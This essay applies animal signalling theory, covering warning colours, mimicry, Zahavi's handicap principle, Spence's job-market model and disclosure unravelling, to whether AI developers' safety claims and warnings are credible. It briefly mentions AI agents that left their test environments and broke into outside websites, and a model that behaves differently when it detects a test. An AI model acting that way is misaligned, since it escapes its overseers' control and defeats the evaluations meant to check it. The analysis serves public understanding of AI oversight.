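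A recent field experiment fits the learning account. Thompson and Portugal (2025), in *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, put out pastry caterpillars in Britain, some green and some black and yellow. While both kinds were edible, birds took them at similar rates, so the bright pattern alone gave no protection. When the researchers added quinine to the black-and-yellow ones, birds took fewer of those than of the green ones. The pattern apparently protected the pastry only after it had become a sign of bad taste. (Baiting pastry with quinine cannot, of course, show whether a live caterpillar pays anything for its pigment.)

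An older and simpler account of why toxic animals are bright goes back to Alfred Russel Wallace and the geneticist R. A. Fisher. Most edible prey are camouflaged, so a toxic animal that looks as different from them as possible is less likely to be mistaken for one and killed. On this account too, the benefit of bright colour comes from being distinctive, and its cost is incidental.

Defenders of costly signals have two main replies. The first is that competition for antioxidants could be the missing physiological link, as Blount and colleagues proposed. Their monarch paper adds that a direct exchange of molecules may not be necessary, because colour can depend on an animal's condition if the pathways that produce it rely on the same basic processes in the cell. This answers the objection that no such link is conceivable, but experiments have not yet shown how common it is. The second reply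 is that the handicap need not come from making the pigment. If bright colour attracts attacks, and weakly defended animals survive fewer of them, the colour is a greater handicap for those animals even if the pigment takes no resources to make.

The second reply seems stronger to the extent that predators taste what they catch, and Guilford and Dawkins's criticism of production costs mostly doesn't apply to it. Guilford himself published the go-slow idea a year after that criticism. But the reply also changes what step 2 means. Faking now harms an animal because of what predators do to bluffers, and the colour itself may take almost no resources to produce.

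Qualitative honesty may not require even this much. Summers, Speed and colleagues (2015), in *Are aposematic signals honest?*, stress how far the interests of predator and prey coincide. A toxic frog and a bird both do better if the bird leaves the frog alone. When both sides benefit from the same outcome, a signal can be reliable without much cost. The problem comes from edible prey, whose interests conflict with the bird's.

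### Mimics within and between species

Many edible animals successfully copy warning colours. Chittka and Osorio (2007) give the example of hoverflies, Batesian mimics with the yellow and black stripes of wasps but no sting. An attentive person can easily see that many of them are flies, yet the stripes still protect them better than plain brown would. Chittka and Osorio cite experiments from 1935 in which laboratory-raised birds that had never encountered these insects eagerly attacked bees, wasps and their mimics, and later learned to reject them.

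Hoverflies are harmless but have wasp-like stripes, which is a problem for any theory that the drawbacks of bright colour keep undefended animals from using it. Mimicry protects less well as mimics become more common, and this at least partly limits their numbers. Suppose a bird gains one unit of food from eating a harmless striped insect and loses the equivalent of four from attacking a wasp. Attacking striped insects then benefits the bird, on average, only if more than 80% of them are harmless. While mimics are rare, nearly every bird's experience with striped insects is bad, so stripes protect mimics almost as well as if every striped insect were a wasp. As mimics spread, more birds find that striped insects are worth attacking, and both mimics and wasps suffer more attacks. If the sting is worse, mimics can make up a larger share of striped insects before birds benefit from attacking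 them.

Rare mimics can also succeed with a poor likeness. According to *Pattern Matters in the Aposematic Colouration of Papilio polytes Butterflies*, even a slight resemblance benefits mimics when the defended species is relatively abundant, and the added benefit of a closer likeness may then be too small to outweigh its disadvantages.

Mimicry could even help produce the correlation between colour and toxicity. Defended animals benefit from looking different from their mimics, so they may evolve ever more conspicuous patterns while the mimics follow. White and Umbers list this among the mechanisms that could make more toxic species or populations brighter, and it would not require pigment and poison to compete for resources.

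Automimicry is a more awkward case because the mimics are edible individuals in a mostly toxic population of their own species. Mattila and colleagues note that several studies have found such individuals among *Heliconius* butterflies. A hoverfly has the wrong body shape for a wasp, but an automimic may have no visible flaw, so a predator may be unable to identify it by sight.

Automimics ought to spread, because their toxic neighbours' reputation protects them while they avoid whatever burden the toxin imposes. The same incentive exists in the resource model. If the average animal has five units of toxin, predators attack about 61% of the animals they meet, and if the average is zero, they attack all of them. But a single animal that drops its toxin barely changes the average, so it keeps nearly all of this protection. In the model, lacking toxin harms the animal only once a predator has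 attacked it.

*Automimicry destabilizes aposematism* (2004) reports an experiment on this problem with domestic chicks. The chicks could eat brown crumbs, which were always edible, or green crumbs, which were all bitter, all edible or a mixture. They sampled the green crumbs differently depending on how many were edible. The results also suggest that the chicks could tell edible green crumbs from bitter ones by tasting them. In a real population, predators that did this would spare the toxic animals and remove the automimics.

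The paper concludes that warning colours are stable only because some predators are not deterred by them, a result its authors call somewhat surprising. If every bird avoided brightly coloured insects, birds would never attack an edible insect with bright wings, and its descendants would multiply until bright colours were a poor sign of poison. Bright colours are riskier for edible insects than for poisonous ones only as long as some birds keep testing brightly coloured prey.

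## Why a high price alone does not make a signal honest

Zahavi believed that the waste itself makes a signal believable. He proposed this idea, which he called the handicap principle, in 1975 to explain the peacock's tail, and later extended it to all communication in nature, even between the cells of one body. In his account, a male who has grown a long tail and is still alive must be strong, because a weak male with the same tail would probably have died. In a 1997 book, he and his wife, Avishag Zahavi, wrote that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

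A high cost does not by itself make a signal honest, so readers cannot judge a safety disclosure only by how much it cost the developer. A closely related principle does hold.

### Zahavi's two ideas, and Spence's earlier one

Zahavi's idea soon drew objections, and *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces their history. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out that a female who chooses a handicapped male passes the handicap on to her sons, and it isn't obvious that the father's other qualities make up for it. Early mathematical models did not support the idea. Richard Dawkins remarked that by the same logic, selection should favour males with one leg and one eye. Penn and Számadó add that the reasoning is circular, since it holds that costly signals evolve because they are reliable and are reliable because they are costly.

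In 1977 Zahavi published a second idea in a two-page letter. He suggested that males adjust their display to their own condition, and that a display of a given size costs a weak male more than a strong one. He later described a reliable signal as "more costly to a cheater than to an honest individual". Unlike his first idea, this one makes reliability depend on the difference in cost between two signallers, not on how high the cost is.

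Economists already had a model of this. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can identify able applicants when everyone claims to be able. In his simplest example, an able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one 1. Education teaches them nothing useful, but each unit costs the less able worker 1 in money and effort and the able worker half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

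Meeting a degree requirement of *y* costs a less able applicant *y* and an able applicant *y*/2, and either would earn 1 more with the degree. The less able applicant therefore stays away if *y* is above 1, while the able applicant studies if *y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants perfectly, even though the degree itself is useless.

A requirement of 1.9 sorts applicants no better than a requirement of 1.1, although the able spend 0.95 to meet it instead of 0.55. LSE's course notes *Signaling and Screening* (2009) state that such a model has infinitely many equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour alone. Honest signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If half the applicants are able and no one can signal, employers will pay everybody the average of 1.5, which is more than either group keeps once the able start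 buying degrees.

### Grafen's model

Many biologists came round to Zahavi after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. Maynard Smith apologised to Zahavi in public, and Dawkins withdrew his scepticism. In the example that Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) analyse in *A general signalling theory*, a male's fitness is

p^r × q^a

Here *q* is the male's true quality, between 0 and 1, *a* is the size of his display, and *p* is the quality females infer from that display. The constant *r* sets how much his mating success depends on this estimate. The first factor is his mating success and the second is his chance of surviving. Each extra unit of display multiplies that chance by *q*, which reduces it by a fifth for a male of quality 0.8 and by three-fifths for a male of quality 0.4.

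The 2025 paper plots the model with *r* = 3 and a minimum display of 2 for the weakest males, whose quality is 0.2. Solving for the equilibrium with these settings gives a display of about 3.7 for a male of quality 0.4 and 7.9 for a male of quality 0.8. Each male does best with the display that matches his quality. If the weaker male copied the stronger one, his mating success would rise eightfold, but his chance of surviving would fall by a factor of almost 50, leaving him with about a sixth of his former fitness. The stronger male would survive more often if he copied the weaker one, but he would give up so many matings that his fitness would fall by two-thirds.

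Grafen concluded that he had vindicated Zahavi and that any signal of quality must be a handicap. Penn and Számadó argue that he misread his own model, which supports Zahavi's second idea but not the first. The calculation above supports their reading. The weaker male stays honest because of what he would lose by cheating, and what the stronger male gives up to signal does not affect that decision.

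### Honest signals that cost nothing

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, turned this criticism into a general proof. They consider a signaller who wants some resource from a receiver, as a chick wants food from its parent. Let *z* be the amount that the signal obtains and *ẑ* the amount the receiver would choose to give if it knew the signaller's true quality, *q*. The signaller's benefit, *B*, keeps rising beyond *ẑ*, which makes it tempting to exaggerate. Something must offset that temptation, and the proof gives the general form of whatever does so:

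T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …

B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at the honest point, and ε is any positive number. If we add *T* to the benefit, most of the terms cancel. Close to the honest point, the signaller's fitness is then

B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)²

The last term keeps the signaller honest, because asking for more or less than *ẑ* reduces its fitness. *D*(*q*) is what an honest signaller of quality *q* gains or loses by signalling. It doesn't change with what the signaller asks for, so it doesn't affect whether exaggerating would raise its fitness. It can be a loss, as Zahavi assumed, but it can also be zero or a gain.

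The terms separate this neatly only when costs and benefits are added together. In models like Grafen's, which multiply survival by mating success, they are partly linked, but honest signals with zero or even negative cost still exist. Grafen found that honest signals were costly because he also assumed that bigger signals always cost more and that the lowest-quality males don't signal and bear no cost. Those assumptions may be reasonable for peacocks, but a signal can be honest without them.

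*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* simulates bacteria with such a free signal. Cooperating bacteria give off a basic chemical signal without losing fitness, while "liars", which don't cooperate, lose fitness by making the same chemical. Liars appeared only where signalling and responding both reduced fitness very little, and even there they were extremely rare.

The proof has limits, which its authors acknowledge. It describes what would keep an honest equilibrium in place but doesn't show that a population would ever reach one, and partly dishonest equilibria may also exist. It also doesn't guarantee that signal strength rises with quality across the whole range, which quantitative honesty requires.

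Experiments on monarchs and milkweed bugs that measure how much a well defended insect gives up to produce its colours can't settle whether those colours are honest. A more direct test would give weakly defended insects the colours of well defended ones and measure how many survive. Blount and colleagues' resource model allows the same test in theory, and insects that bluff this way do badly in it. The same reasoning applies to mimicry. According to the 2025 paper, an edible butterfly and a toxic one can both produce a wing pattern if they face the same trade-off in doing so.

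### How defenders of costly signalling reply

Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen conceded part of this in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (2018), before the 2023 proof appeared. They accept that an honest signaller may lose almost nothing by signalling. But they maintain that whether it loses a little or a lot, its signal is honest for the same reason, which is that a faker would lose more than it gained.

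Their model starts with a trait that is useful for something other than signalling, such as a swallow's tail, which helps it fly. Suppose the best tail length for flying is greater in better males. A poor male who grows a long tail is then further from his own best length than a good male with the same tail, so faking harms him more. If the best length rises steeply with quality, faking is so harmful that good males hardly need to exaggerate. If it rises slowly, faking does little harm, and good males have to grow much longer tails to stay ahead of the imitators. With the model's other settings at 1, the exaggeration approaches 0.5 units when the slope is 2, and 2 units when the slope is 0.5. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that swallows may have started with a steep slope and peacocks with a shallow one.

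This almost reverses the handicap principle. In the model, honest signallers give up a lot when their signal would otherwise be easy to fake. A large sacrifice is therefore not reassuring in itself, since it may show only that the signaller has many plausible imitators.

The critics still object to the phrase "costly signalling" because it leaves out the benefits. A hungry chick might lose as much by begging as a well-fed one, but it gains more from a meal, and that difference alone can make begging honest. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022) also drops the handicap metaphor. It shows that when mating success and survival multiply together, selection favours a rough balance between them, so better males develop bigger signals.

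Much of the remaining dispute is about vocabulary. Both sides agree that an honest signaller may sacrifice very little, and that honesty requires lying to be a net loss for those who would have to lie. Step 2 of the argument about warning colours still holds because it concerns what undefended animals lose by faking, but Zahavi's broader claim that the sacrifice itself guarantees honesty does not.

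### The separating condition

When honest and dishonest signallers would gain equally from being believed, a signal separates them if

cost to the honest < gain from being believed < cost to the dishonest

The costs here are expected costs, which include any penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Together, the two inequalities form the separating condition. The first makes the signal worth sending for those telling the truth, and the second makes it not worth sending for the rest.

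Suppose that being believed is worth 100 to a company, whether or not its claim is true. If the signal costs every company 80, each gains 20 by sending it, so they all send it and readers can't use it to tell which ones are honest. Once readers noticed this, they would be less likely to believe the signal, and the gain would shrink. Raising the price to 120 doesn't help, because then no company sends it. A price that is the same for every company therefore can't separate the honest ones from the dishonest ones.

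Suppose the signal costs only 5 to send, but a company judged to have made a false claim loses 400. Inspectors catch 30% of false claims and wrongly condemn 2% of true ones. An honest company expects to pay 5 + 0.02 × 400 = 13, and a dishonest one 5 + 0.30 × 400 = 125. Only honest companies send the signal, and on average they pay less than a sixth of what the uninformative signal cost.

The table adds two more penalties, with the same inspectors.

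| Price of sending | Penalty | Expected cost to the honest | Expected cost to the dishonest | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | none | 80 | 80 | Both |
| 120 | none | 120 | 120 | Neither |
| 5 | 200 | 9 | 65 | Both |
| 5 | 400 | 13 | 125 | Only the honest |
| 5 | 5,000 | 105 | 1,505 | Neither |

A penalty can be too large or too small. With these inspectors, it must be between about 317 and 4,750. Below that range, companies gain by lying. Above it, even honest companies make no claims, because they fear being wrongly condemned. The range exists only because the inspectors condemn false claims more often than true ones. If they condemned both equally often, no penalty could deter false claims without also deterring true ones.

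Even with a penalty of 400, dishonest companies start sending the signal if the inspectors' success rate falls below about 24% or the value of being believed rises above 125. A signal that was honest in a small market could therefore stop being honest in a large one, even if the inspections and the penalty stay the same.

Animal signals can also be honest when they take no effort to send. Penn and Számadó describe a 1985 model by the biologist Magnus Enquist in which two rivals, each either strong or weak, choose between two such signals before a possible fight. A weak animal that gives the "strong" signal may scare off other weak animals, but it also risks a fight with a strong one. If that fight would harm it more than the bluff would help, it does better to signal that it is weak. A predator that tastes brightly coloured prey before swallowing it similarly checks the signal, as an inspector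 would.

### An experiment with students

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested these ideas on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a computer made each student a signaller or a receiver and secretly assigned each signaller a high or low quality. The signaller chose one of two meaningless symbols, and the receiver decided whether to hand over a resource. Signallers earned 1,200 forints if they got the resource. Receivers earned 1,200 for giving it to a high-quality signaller or refusing it to a low-quality one, so low-quality signallers had a reason to deceive them. Each group played three games under different conditions, and each game lasted 20 rounds, with new partners every round.

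The researchers varied two things and tested all nine combinations. The first was the price of the "strong" symbol for high-quality signallers, who paid 100 forints, paid nothing, or received a bonus of 100. The second was how much more the strong symbol cost than the weak one. The difference was zero for everyone, 1,500 for everyone, or 1,500 for low-quality signallers and 200 for high-quality ones. Only the last of these meets the separating condition, because the prize of 1,200 is more than the extra 200 that high-quality signallers pay but less than the extra 1,500 that low-quality signallers pay.

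The table shows how often signals matched the sender's quality, how often receivers acted on the signal, and how often receivers made the right choice. Guessing would give about 50% in each column.

| Condition | Honest signals | Receivers acted on the signal | Right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both symbols cost the same | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| Strong symbol costs everyone 1,500 more | 56% | 51% | 52% |
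| Strong symbol costs low quality 1,500 more, high quality 200 more | 71% | 66% | 58% |
| High quality earns 100 for the strong symbol | 59% | 56% | 55% |
| High quality pays nothing for it | 57% | 55% | 53% |
| High quality pays 100 for it | 60% | 57% | 52% |

The last three rows regroup the same games by what high-quality signallers paid. That price had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures, but the difference in cost between the two types affected all of them. Contrary to the handicap principle, signals were most honest when the costs differed between types and high-quality signallers earned a bonus for the strong symbol.

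This is good evidence that a signal needn't be a burden to be honest, but the two variables had very different ranges. The price to high-quality signallers varied by only 200 forints, while the gap between symbols varied by up to 1,500. A larger range of prices would have been a stronger test of Zahavi's idea.

Separation was also far from complete. By the last rounds of the games with different costs, more than 90% of low-quality signallers were choosing the weak symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality signallers had settled on the strong one. Receivers in those games could have been right 71% of the time by simply following the signals, but they were right only 58% of the time, largely because they still gave the resource to more than a third of the people who sent the weak symbol. The researchers suggest that players needed more time to learn, and that swapping roles may have made them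 more honest. Even with the right incentives and university students as players, it may take time for a signal to become informative and for receivers to trust it.

### Signals that nobody can fake

An index is a signal that cannot be produced without the quality it shows. A standard example is the roar of a red deer stag. The roar's resonant frequencies seem to depend on the length of the stag's vocal tract, so a small stag may be physically unable to sound like a large one. Spence had used "index" in a related sense, for attributes that a job applicant cannot change, such as height.

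A dishonest sender can't fake an index, but could fake a costly signal and would lose by doing so. In the separating condition, an index makes the cost to the dishonest infinite. It therefore stays reliable when the stakes rise, whereas the companies in the example start lying as soon as being believed is worth more than 125. The orange of a strawberry poison frog is not an index of its poison, because only the poison depends on diet.

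In practice, it is hard to tell whether an animal can't fake a signal or merely has nothing to gain by faking it. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) say that it may be impossible, and that the supposed physical limits behind indices remain untested. They also ask why evolution hasn't found a way around these limits. One answer, from Biernaskie and colleagues, is that selection may favour a tight link between signal and quality because it spares animals the cost of dishonest signals.

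When an outside evaluator tests a company's actual model, the result is closer to an index than the company's own statement about the model, but it falls short of one if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

### When silence gives the game away

Costs are unnecessary if the audience can check a claim as soon as someone makes it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that under certain conditions a seller who can prove the quality of a product will do so even if nobody requires it. The seller does this because buyers assume the worst about a seller who says nothing.

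Suppose an evaluator gives many developers safety scores, spread evenly from 0 to 100. A developer may publish its score or keep it private but cannot alter it. If no one publishes, a reader's best guess for each developer is 50, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. The average among those still silent is then 25, so every developer above 25 gains by publishing. The next average is 12.5, and so on. In the end, only a developer with the lowest possible score has no reason to publish, so readers can infer that a silent developer has that score.

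Being vague doesn't help a developer either, for the same reason. If a developer proves only that it scored "above 60", readers should assume the score is just above 60, because a developer that scored 80 would have said so.

The result depends on several assumptions, and dropping any of them gives poor performers somewhere to hide.

Developers have to lose nothing by publishing their scores. If publishing hurts a developer as much as losing ten points would, for instance by giving secrets away to competitors, the process stops early and every developer scoring below 20 stays silent. Readers also have to know that the developer has a score. If a quarter of developers have never taken the test and can't prove that they haven't, tested developers who score below about 33 can stay silent and pass for untested.

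Readers must also draw the right conclusion from silence. If they all keep assuming that a silent developer is average, every developer below 50 can safely say nothing. Receivers in the Budapest experiment often rewarded the weak symbol even when it was a good sign of low quality, so this worry seems realistic, although the experiment used a different kind of game.

Finally, the developer must not be able to choose among many pieces of evidence without the reader's knowledge. Suppose it runs ten independent tests, each of which even an unsafe model has a 50% chance of passing. Such a model will pass at least one test about 999 times in a thousand, which gives the developer a result to publish. That result would be true and anyone could verify it, but a reader who didn't know about the other nine tests wouldn't notice that their results were missing.

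## Where developers resemble warning-coloured prey and where they do not

The separating condition is general, so in principle it could hold for both frogs and companies. Whether it does depends on what we count as a company's equivalent of the poison, the colour and the bite. There are two reasonable ways to match them, and they lead to nearly opposite conclusions about how much readers should trust developers' safety claims.

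*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) came close to making this comparison by applying evolutionary signalling theory to AI developers. It treats a signal as anything observable that carries information about a company, including an audit the company agrees to or a test result it leaves out. It mentions poison frogs only briefly, as an example of a signal that is fairly easy to fake, because harmless frogs can and do copy their colours. It contrasts them with Thomson's gazelle, which leaps high when it sees a predator. A gazelle too stiff to escape would struggle to leap like this, so anyone designing trustworthy disclosures might prefer signals that are similarly hard to fake.

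Rosenstock regards a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as two views of the same incentive, which fits the separating condition. In an earlier model by Rosenstock and O'Connor, players who had betrayed a partner could apologise, and cooperation could evolve if apologies carried a cost or were somewhat hard to fake. This also required the same players to meet often enough and some of them to accept an apology despite the risk of another betrayal.

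### Two ways to match the parts

In a reassurance reading of the comparison, safety corresponds to toxicity and a prominent safety claim corresponds to colour. In an alarm reading, the model's danger corresponds to toxicity and the developer's public warning about it corresponds to colour. Steps 3 and 4 of the argument assume the reassurance reading.

| Part | Poison frog | Reassurance reading | Alarm reading |
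|---|---|---|---|
| Signaller | Frog | Developer | Developer |
| Receiver | Bird or other predator | Regulators, customers, investors, rivals | Regulators, customers, investors, rivals |
| Hidden quality | Alkaloids in the skin | Safety of the model and of the developer's practices | Danger of the model |
| Signal | Conspicuous colour | Prominent claim that the risk is low | Public warning that the risk is high |
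| Response if believed | The bird leaves the frog alone | Receivers let the developer carry on | Receivers test, regulate or slow the developer, or invest in it |
| Test | A bite | Outside evaluation, or an accident | Outside evaluation, or an accident |
| Faker | Harmless frog with bright skin | Unsafe developer with a confident claim | Developer of a harmless model with a dire warning |
| Punishment for faking | The bird eats the frog | Fines, lawsuits, lost trust | Lost credibility |

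The hidden quality is harder to define for a developer than for a frog. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* lists what outsiders would have to be confident about. The developer must not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let thieves steal a model and cause one. Its statements about risks and about how people use its technology must be complete and accurate. It must have no plans to harm anyone, and any change in those plans must be visible early enough for others to act. A developer could have excellent tests but poor server security, and outsiders couldn't tell this from a single claim that the risk is low.

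### Why the alarm reading is closer to the biology

Under the alarm reading, the signal is a warning of danger, as it is with frogs, and the receiver can make the same two mistakes. A bird that ignores an honest warning swallows poison, while one that heeds a false warning misses a meal, which is usually the smaller loss. Likewise, ignoring a true warning about an AI model could end in catastrophe, while heeding a false one would delay a useful product. If the signal is instead a claim that the model is safe, the disastrous mistake is to believe it when it is false.

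Suppose missing a real danger is 99 times as bad as reacting to a false alarm. A reader should then heed warnings as long as more than one in 100 is true, but accept safety claims only if fewer than one in 100 is false. As that ratio rises, readers should need less evidence to heed a warning and more to accept a safety claim. The same calculation gave the 80% threshold for striped insects.

One drawback of being easy to alarm is that it protects poor imitations. Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, asked 30 staff and students to "attack" or skip blue and yellow rectangles on a screen. Attacking a harmless mimic earned a point. Attacking defended prey lost a point and brought either a mild electric shock or just a vibration from a wristband, depending on the player's group. Both groups recognised the defended prey about equally well,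 but the players who risked a shock also avoided mimics that looked less like it. Measured by the share of blue pixels, mimics that escaped attack differed from the defended pattern by about six percentage points more in the shock group than in the vibration group.

Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *From Cues to Signals*, let self-copying computer programs evolve as predators and prey. Predators almost always evolved to avoid poisonous prey once eating one destroyed more than about a fifth of their stored food. Below that level they often did not. Mimics showed a clear tendency to look poisonous only above that level, because predators' avoidance of poisonous prey made it useful to resemble them. If AI works the same way, exaggerated warnings should become more common as governments start to listen, and they won't need to be very convincing.

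*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on whether AI models scheme against people, objects to treating weak evidence as strong because the stakes are high. It says this can lead to groupthink and confirmation bias, and that research which isn't credible harms the whole field. The objection seems right about what to believe, but a reader who thinks a warning is probably false can still take precautions, as people do when a fire alarm rings. However, people stop leaving the building if the alarm rings every day.

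The alarm reading fits less well once the receiver believes the signal. A frog benefits from its warning because a bird that heeds it goes away, but a government that heeds a developer's warning may scrutinise the developer more closely, with tests and new rules. These would presumably be a greater burden for a developer whose model really is dangerous, since a harmless model would pass a pre-release test and a dangerous one might have to wait. Attention from regulators may therefore harm the honest developer most, whereas step 2 requires it to harm the bluffer most, as attention from predators does with frogs.

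No one is likely to fine a company because its model is safer than advertised. If safety claims are read as reassurance, the risks of faking are closer to those the frog faces, because an unsafe developer that attracts inspectors has more to lose than a safe one.

### What developers gain by sounding the alarm

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said the most advanced American models were powerful enough to be dangerous, and called for regulation and independent tests before release. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain.

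Two possible motives were money and political influence before the midterm elections in November. Both companies were expected to list on a nervous stock market, and Burke reported that they used the debate to present themselves as cautious market leaders when they needed capital. The experts, analysts and former government evaluators whom Burke interviewed also thought the companies wanted public favour and a chance to set the terms for their own safety measures.

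Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, went further in a version of the report published by Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). He argued that the largest companies can hold back smaller competitors by posing as the safest bet for investors and chipmakers, and so build "a wall or a moat" with safety as the reason. If he is right, the warnings separate companies by size and access to capital, and are little help in telling whose models are dangerous.

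Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that AI companies are more comfortable with talk of unproven threats to humanity than with talk of harms that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons. A prominent warning about one danger can therefore draw attention away from another, which frogs' warning colours don't seem to do.

In reply, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI noted that her company had recently paused the training of its most advanced models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also describes the warnings as years old, which counts against the idea that the companies invented them for a stock listing. But it adds that the business of building AI had grown enormously in the meantime. Years of warnings evidently did not ruin the companies,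 so giving them can't have been very expensive.

Most of the evidence about developers' motives is inference from timing, and even proof that a developer warns out of self-interest wouldn't show that the warning is false, since a poisonous frog also benefits from its warning colours. The better test is whether a developer with harmless models would gain just as much from the same warning.

How credible a developer's warning about its own model is depends on what the warning is about. A warning that a model could break into computer networks also advertises its programming skills, which may be what an investor mainly cares about. But customers use the models every day, so a developer that exaggerated those skills would soon disappoint them. Customers have no similar way to discover whether a model secretly pursues its own aims, so a developer with a capable, well-behaved model could warn of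 misalignment and sell just as much. Developers' warnings are therefore better evidence that a model is capable than that it is misaligned.

Some of the warnings came from employees. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in September and called for a pause in development. Resigning meant giving up the same salary whether or not the danger was real, but someone who did not believe in the danger would have had less reason to resign. The resignation is therefore decent evidence that Coxon was sincerely worried, but not that the worry is correct.

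### Shared interests and opposed ones

A safe developer and the public both gain if the public lets the developer carry on, just as a toxic frog and a bird both gain if the bird leaves the frog alone. If the public lets an unsafe developer carry on, the developer gains and the public loses, much as a bird loses when it spares a harmless mimic. But the public could lose more than the bird, which only misses a meal.

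Another difference from warning-coloured prey is that even an honest developer may disagree with the public about which risks are acceptable. Suppose a new model would earn its developer 10 and benefit everyone else by 10, with a 1% risk of an accident that costs the public 5,000. The developer could pay at most 100 of that before going bankrupt. Its expected loss is therefore 1, so it wants to release the model, while the public's expected loss is about 50. Both sides can agree that the risk is exactly 1% and still disagree about the release. Calling a model safe means calling its risk acceptable, which combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement about who should bear it, and no signal can make that judgement honest or dishonest.

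Brundage replies that many parties still benefit from credible signals. Developers want trust, governments want citizens to trust their services, and a company that knows its competitors are taking precautions has less reason to cut corners. This is a good argument for building ways to check claims, but it doesn't remove the disagreement about how much risk to take once everyone knows the risk.

Governments may also believe a warning and carry on regardless, just as a very hungry bird will eat prey that it knows to be mildly toxic. A more honest colour would not stop the bird. Axios reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In July, Axios had estimated that about 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI.

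### Frequent bites and rare catastrophes

Predators keep testing defended prey after learning to recognise it. *The Relationship between Sympatric Defended Species Depends upon Predators' Discriminatory Behaviour* reports an experiment in which starlings learned which background colours marked edible mealworms and which marked chemically defended ones. After two sessions, they kept eating the defended mealworms at a steady rate for the remaining six. They can keep testing because the poison is mild enough for a starling to survive a bad mealworm and use what it has learned.

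Nobody can learn about an AI catastrophe that way. Coral snakes are a closer parallel because, as the biologist Karin Pfennig put it, "all it takes is one bite and you're dead". Some predators avoid the snakes without any experience of them. In *Innate Recognition of Coral Snake Pattern by a Possible Avian Predator* (1975), hand-reared motmots, a kind of tropical bird, avoided a pattern of red and yellow rings but readily attacked green and blue rings, and red and yellow stripes. Pfennig and her colleagues report that harmless snakes with similar rings lose their protection where coral snakes don't live (*snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat*, University of Texas at Austin, 2001).

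So a warning can work even if no individual survives testing it. But coral snakes' warning works because the snakes killed incautious predators over many generations, so natural selection favoured cautious ones. Catastrophes could not select for caution among human societies in this way, because there are too few societies.

People can, however, learn from other people's mistakes, as birds can from other birds'. In *Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure*, Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues (2021) offered wild blue tits and great tits near Cambridge almond flakes in pairs of colours, with one colour in each pair tasting bad. Electronic tags recorded the choices of 191 birds, and within eight days fewer than a tenth of visits were to the bad-tasting almonds. Birds whose usual companions had eaten more of the bad almonds were less likely to choose them. The researchers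 inferred who had watched whom from the birds' normal feeding groups, so the evidence for learning by watching is indirect. Seeing others eat good almonds had a weaker and less consistent effect.

It may also be enough for a few receivers to do the testing. In the parks of Nanning, He and colleagues counted 29 bird species but saw only four attack the study's mealworms. Regulators could similarly rely on a few third-party evaluators and on evidence from smaller accidents. The Associated Press lists several such accidents from 2026, including AI agents that left their test environments and broke into outside websites.

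Small accidents may not change developers' behaviour. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the loser gets almost nothing. In the model, a limited disaster makes the competitors more worried about the danger, but each still has nearly as much reason to hurry. They may even speed up, depending on what they believe about themselves and their rivals. A disaster helps only if it is bad enough to bring about new rules that change the payoffs, such as liability for harm. A developer may therefore still want to win the race after seeing a rival's accident, whereas a starling that tastes quinine loses interest in the mealworm.

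### A few rivals that watch one another

A bird meets many frogs and learns to judge them by colour, so mimics damage the reputation of every frog that looks like them. There are few leading AI developers, and readers of their safety claims know them by name. Rosenstock gives the example of a vendor who sells two kilograms of rice as five. The customer stops trusting the vendor but still trusts the kilogram as a unit. Regulators can likewise hold a false claim against the company that made it, an advantage the bird lacks. But a handful of companies provides too little data to estimate how reliable a certain kind of claim usually is.

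Rivals are also an audience for a developer's safety claims. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The result is what the paper calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. Because each lab fears losing its place in the race, it sets too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action.

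The paper's other main result is that a lab can undermine trust in whatever evidence the labs share if it selectively discloses evidence to make a warning look more severe.

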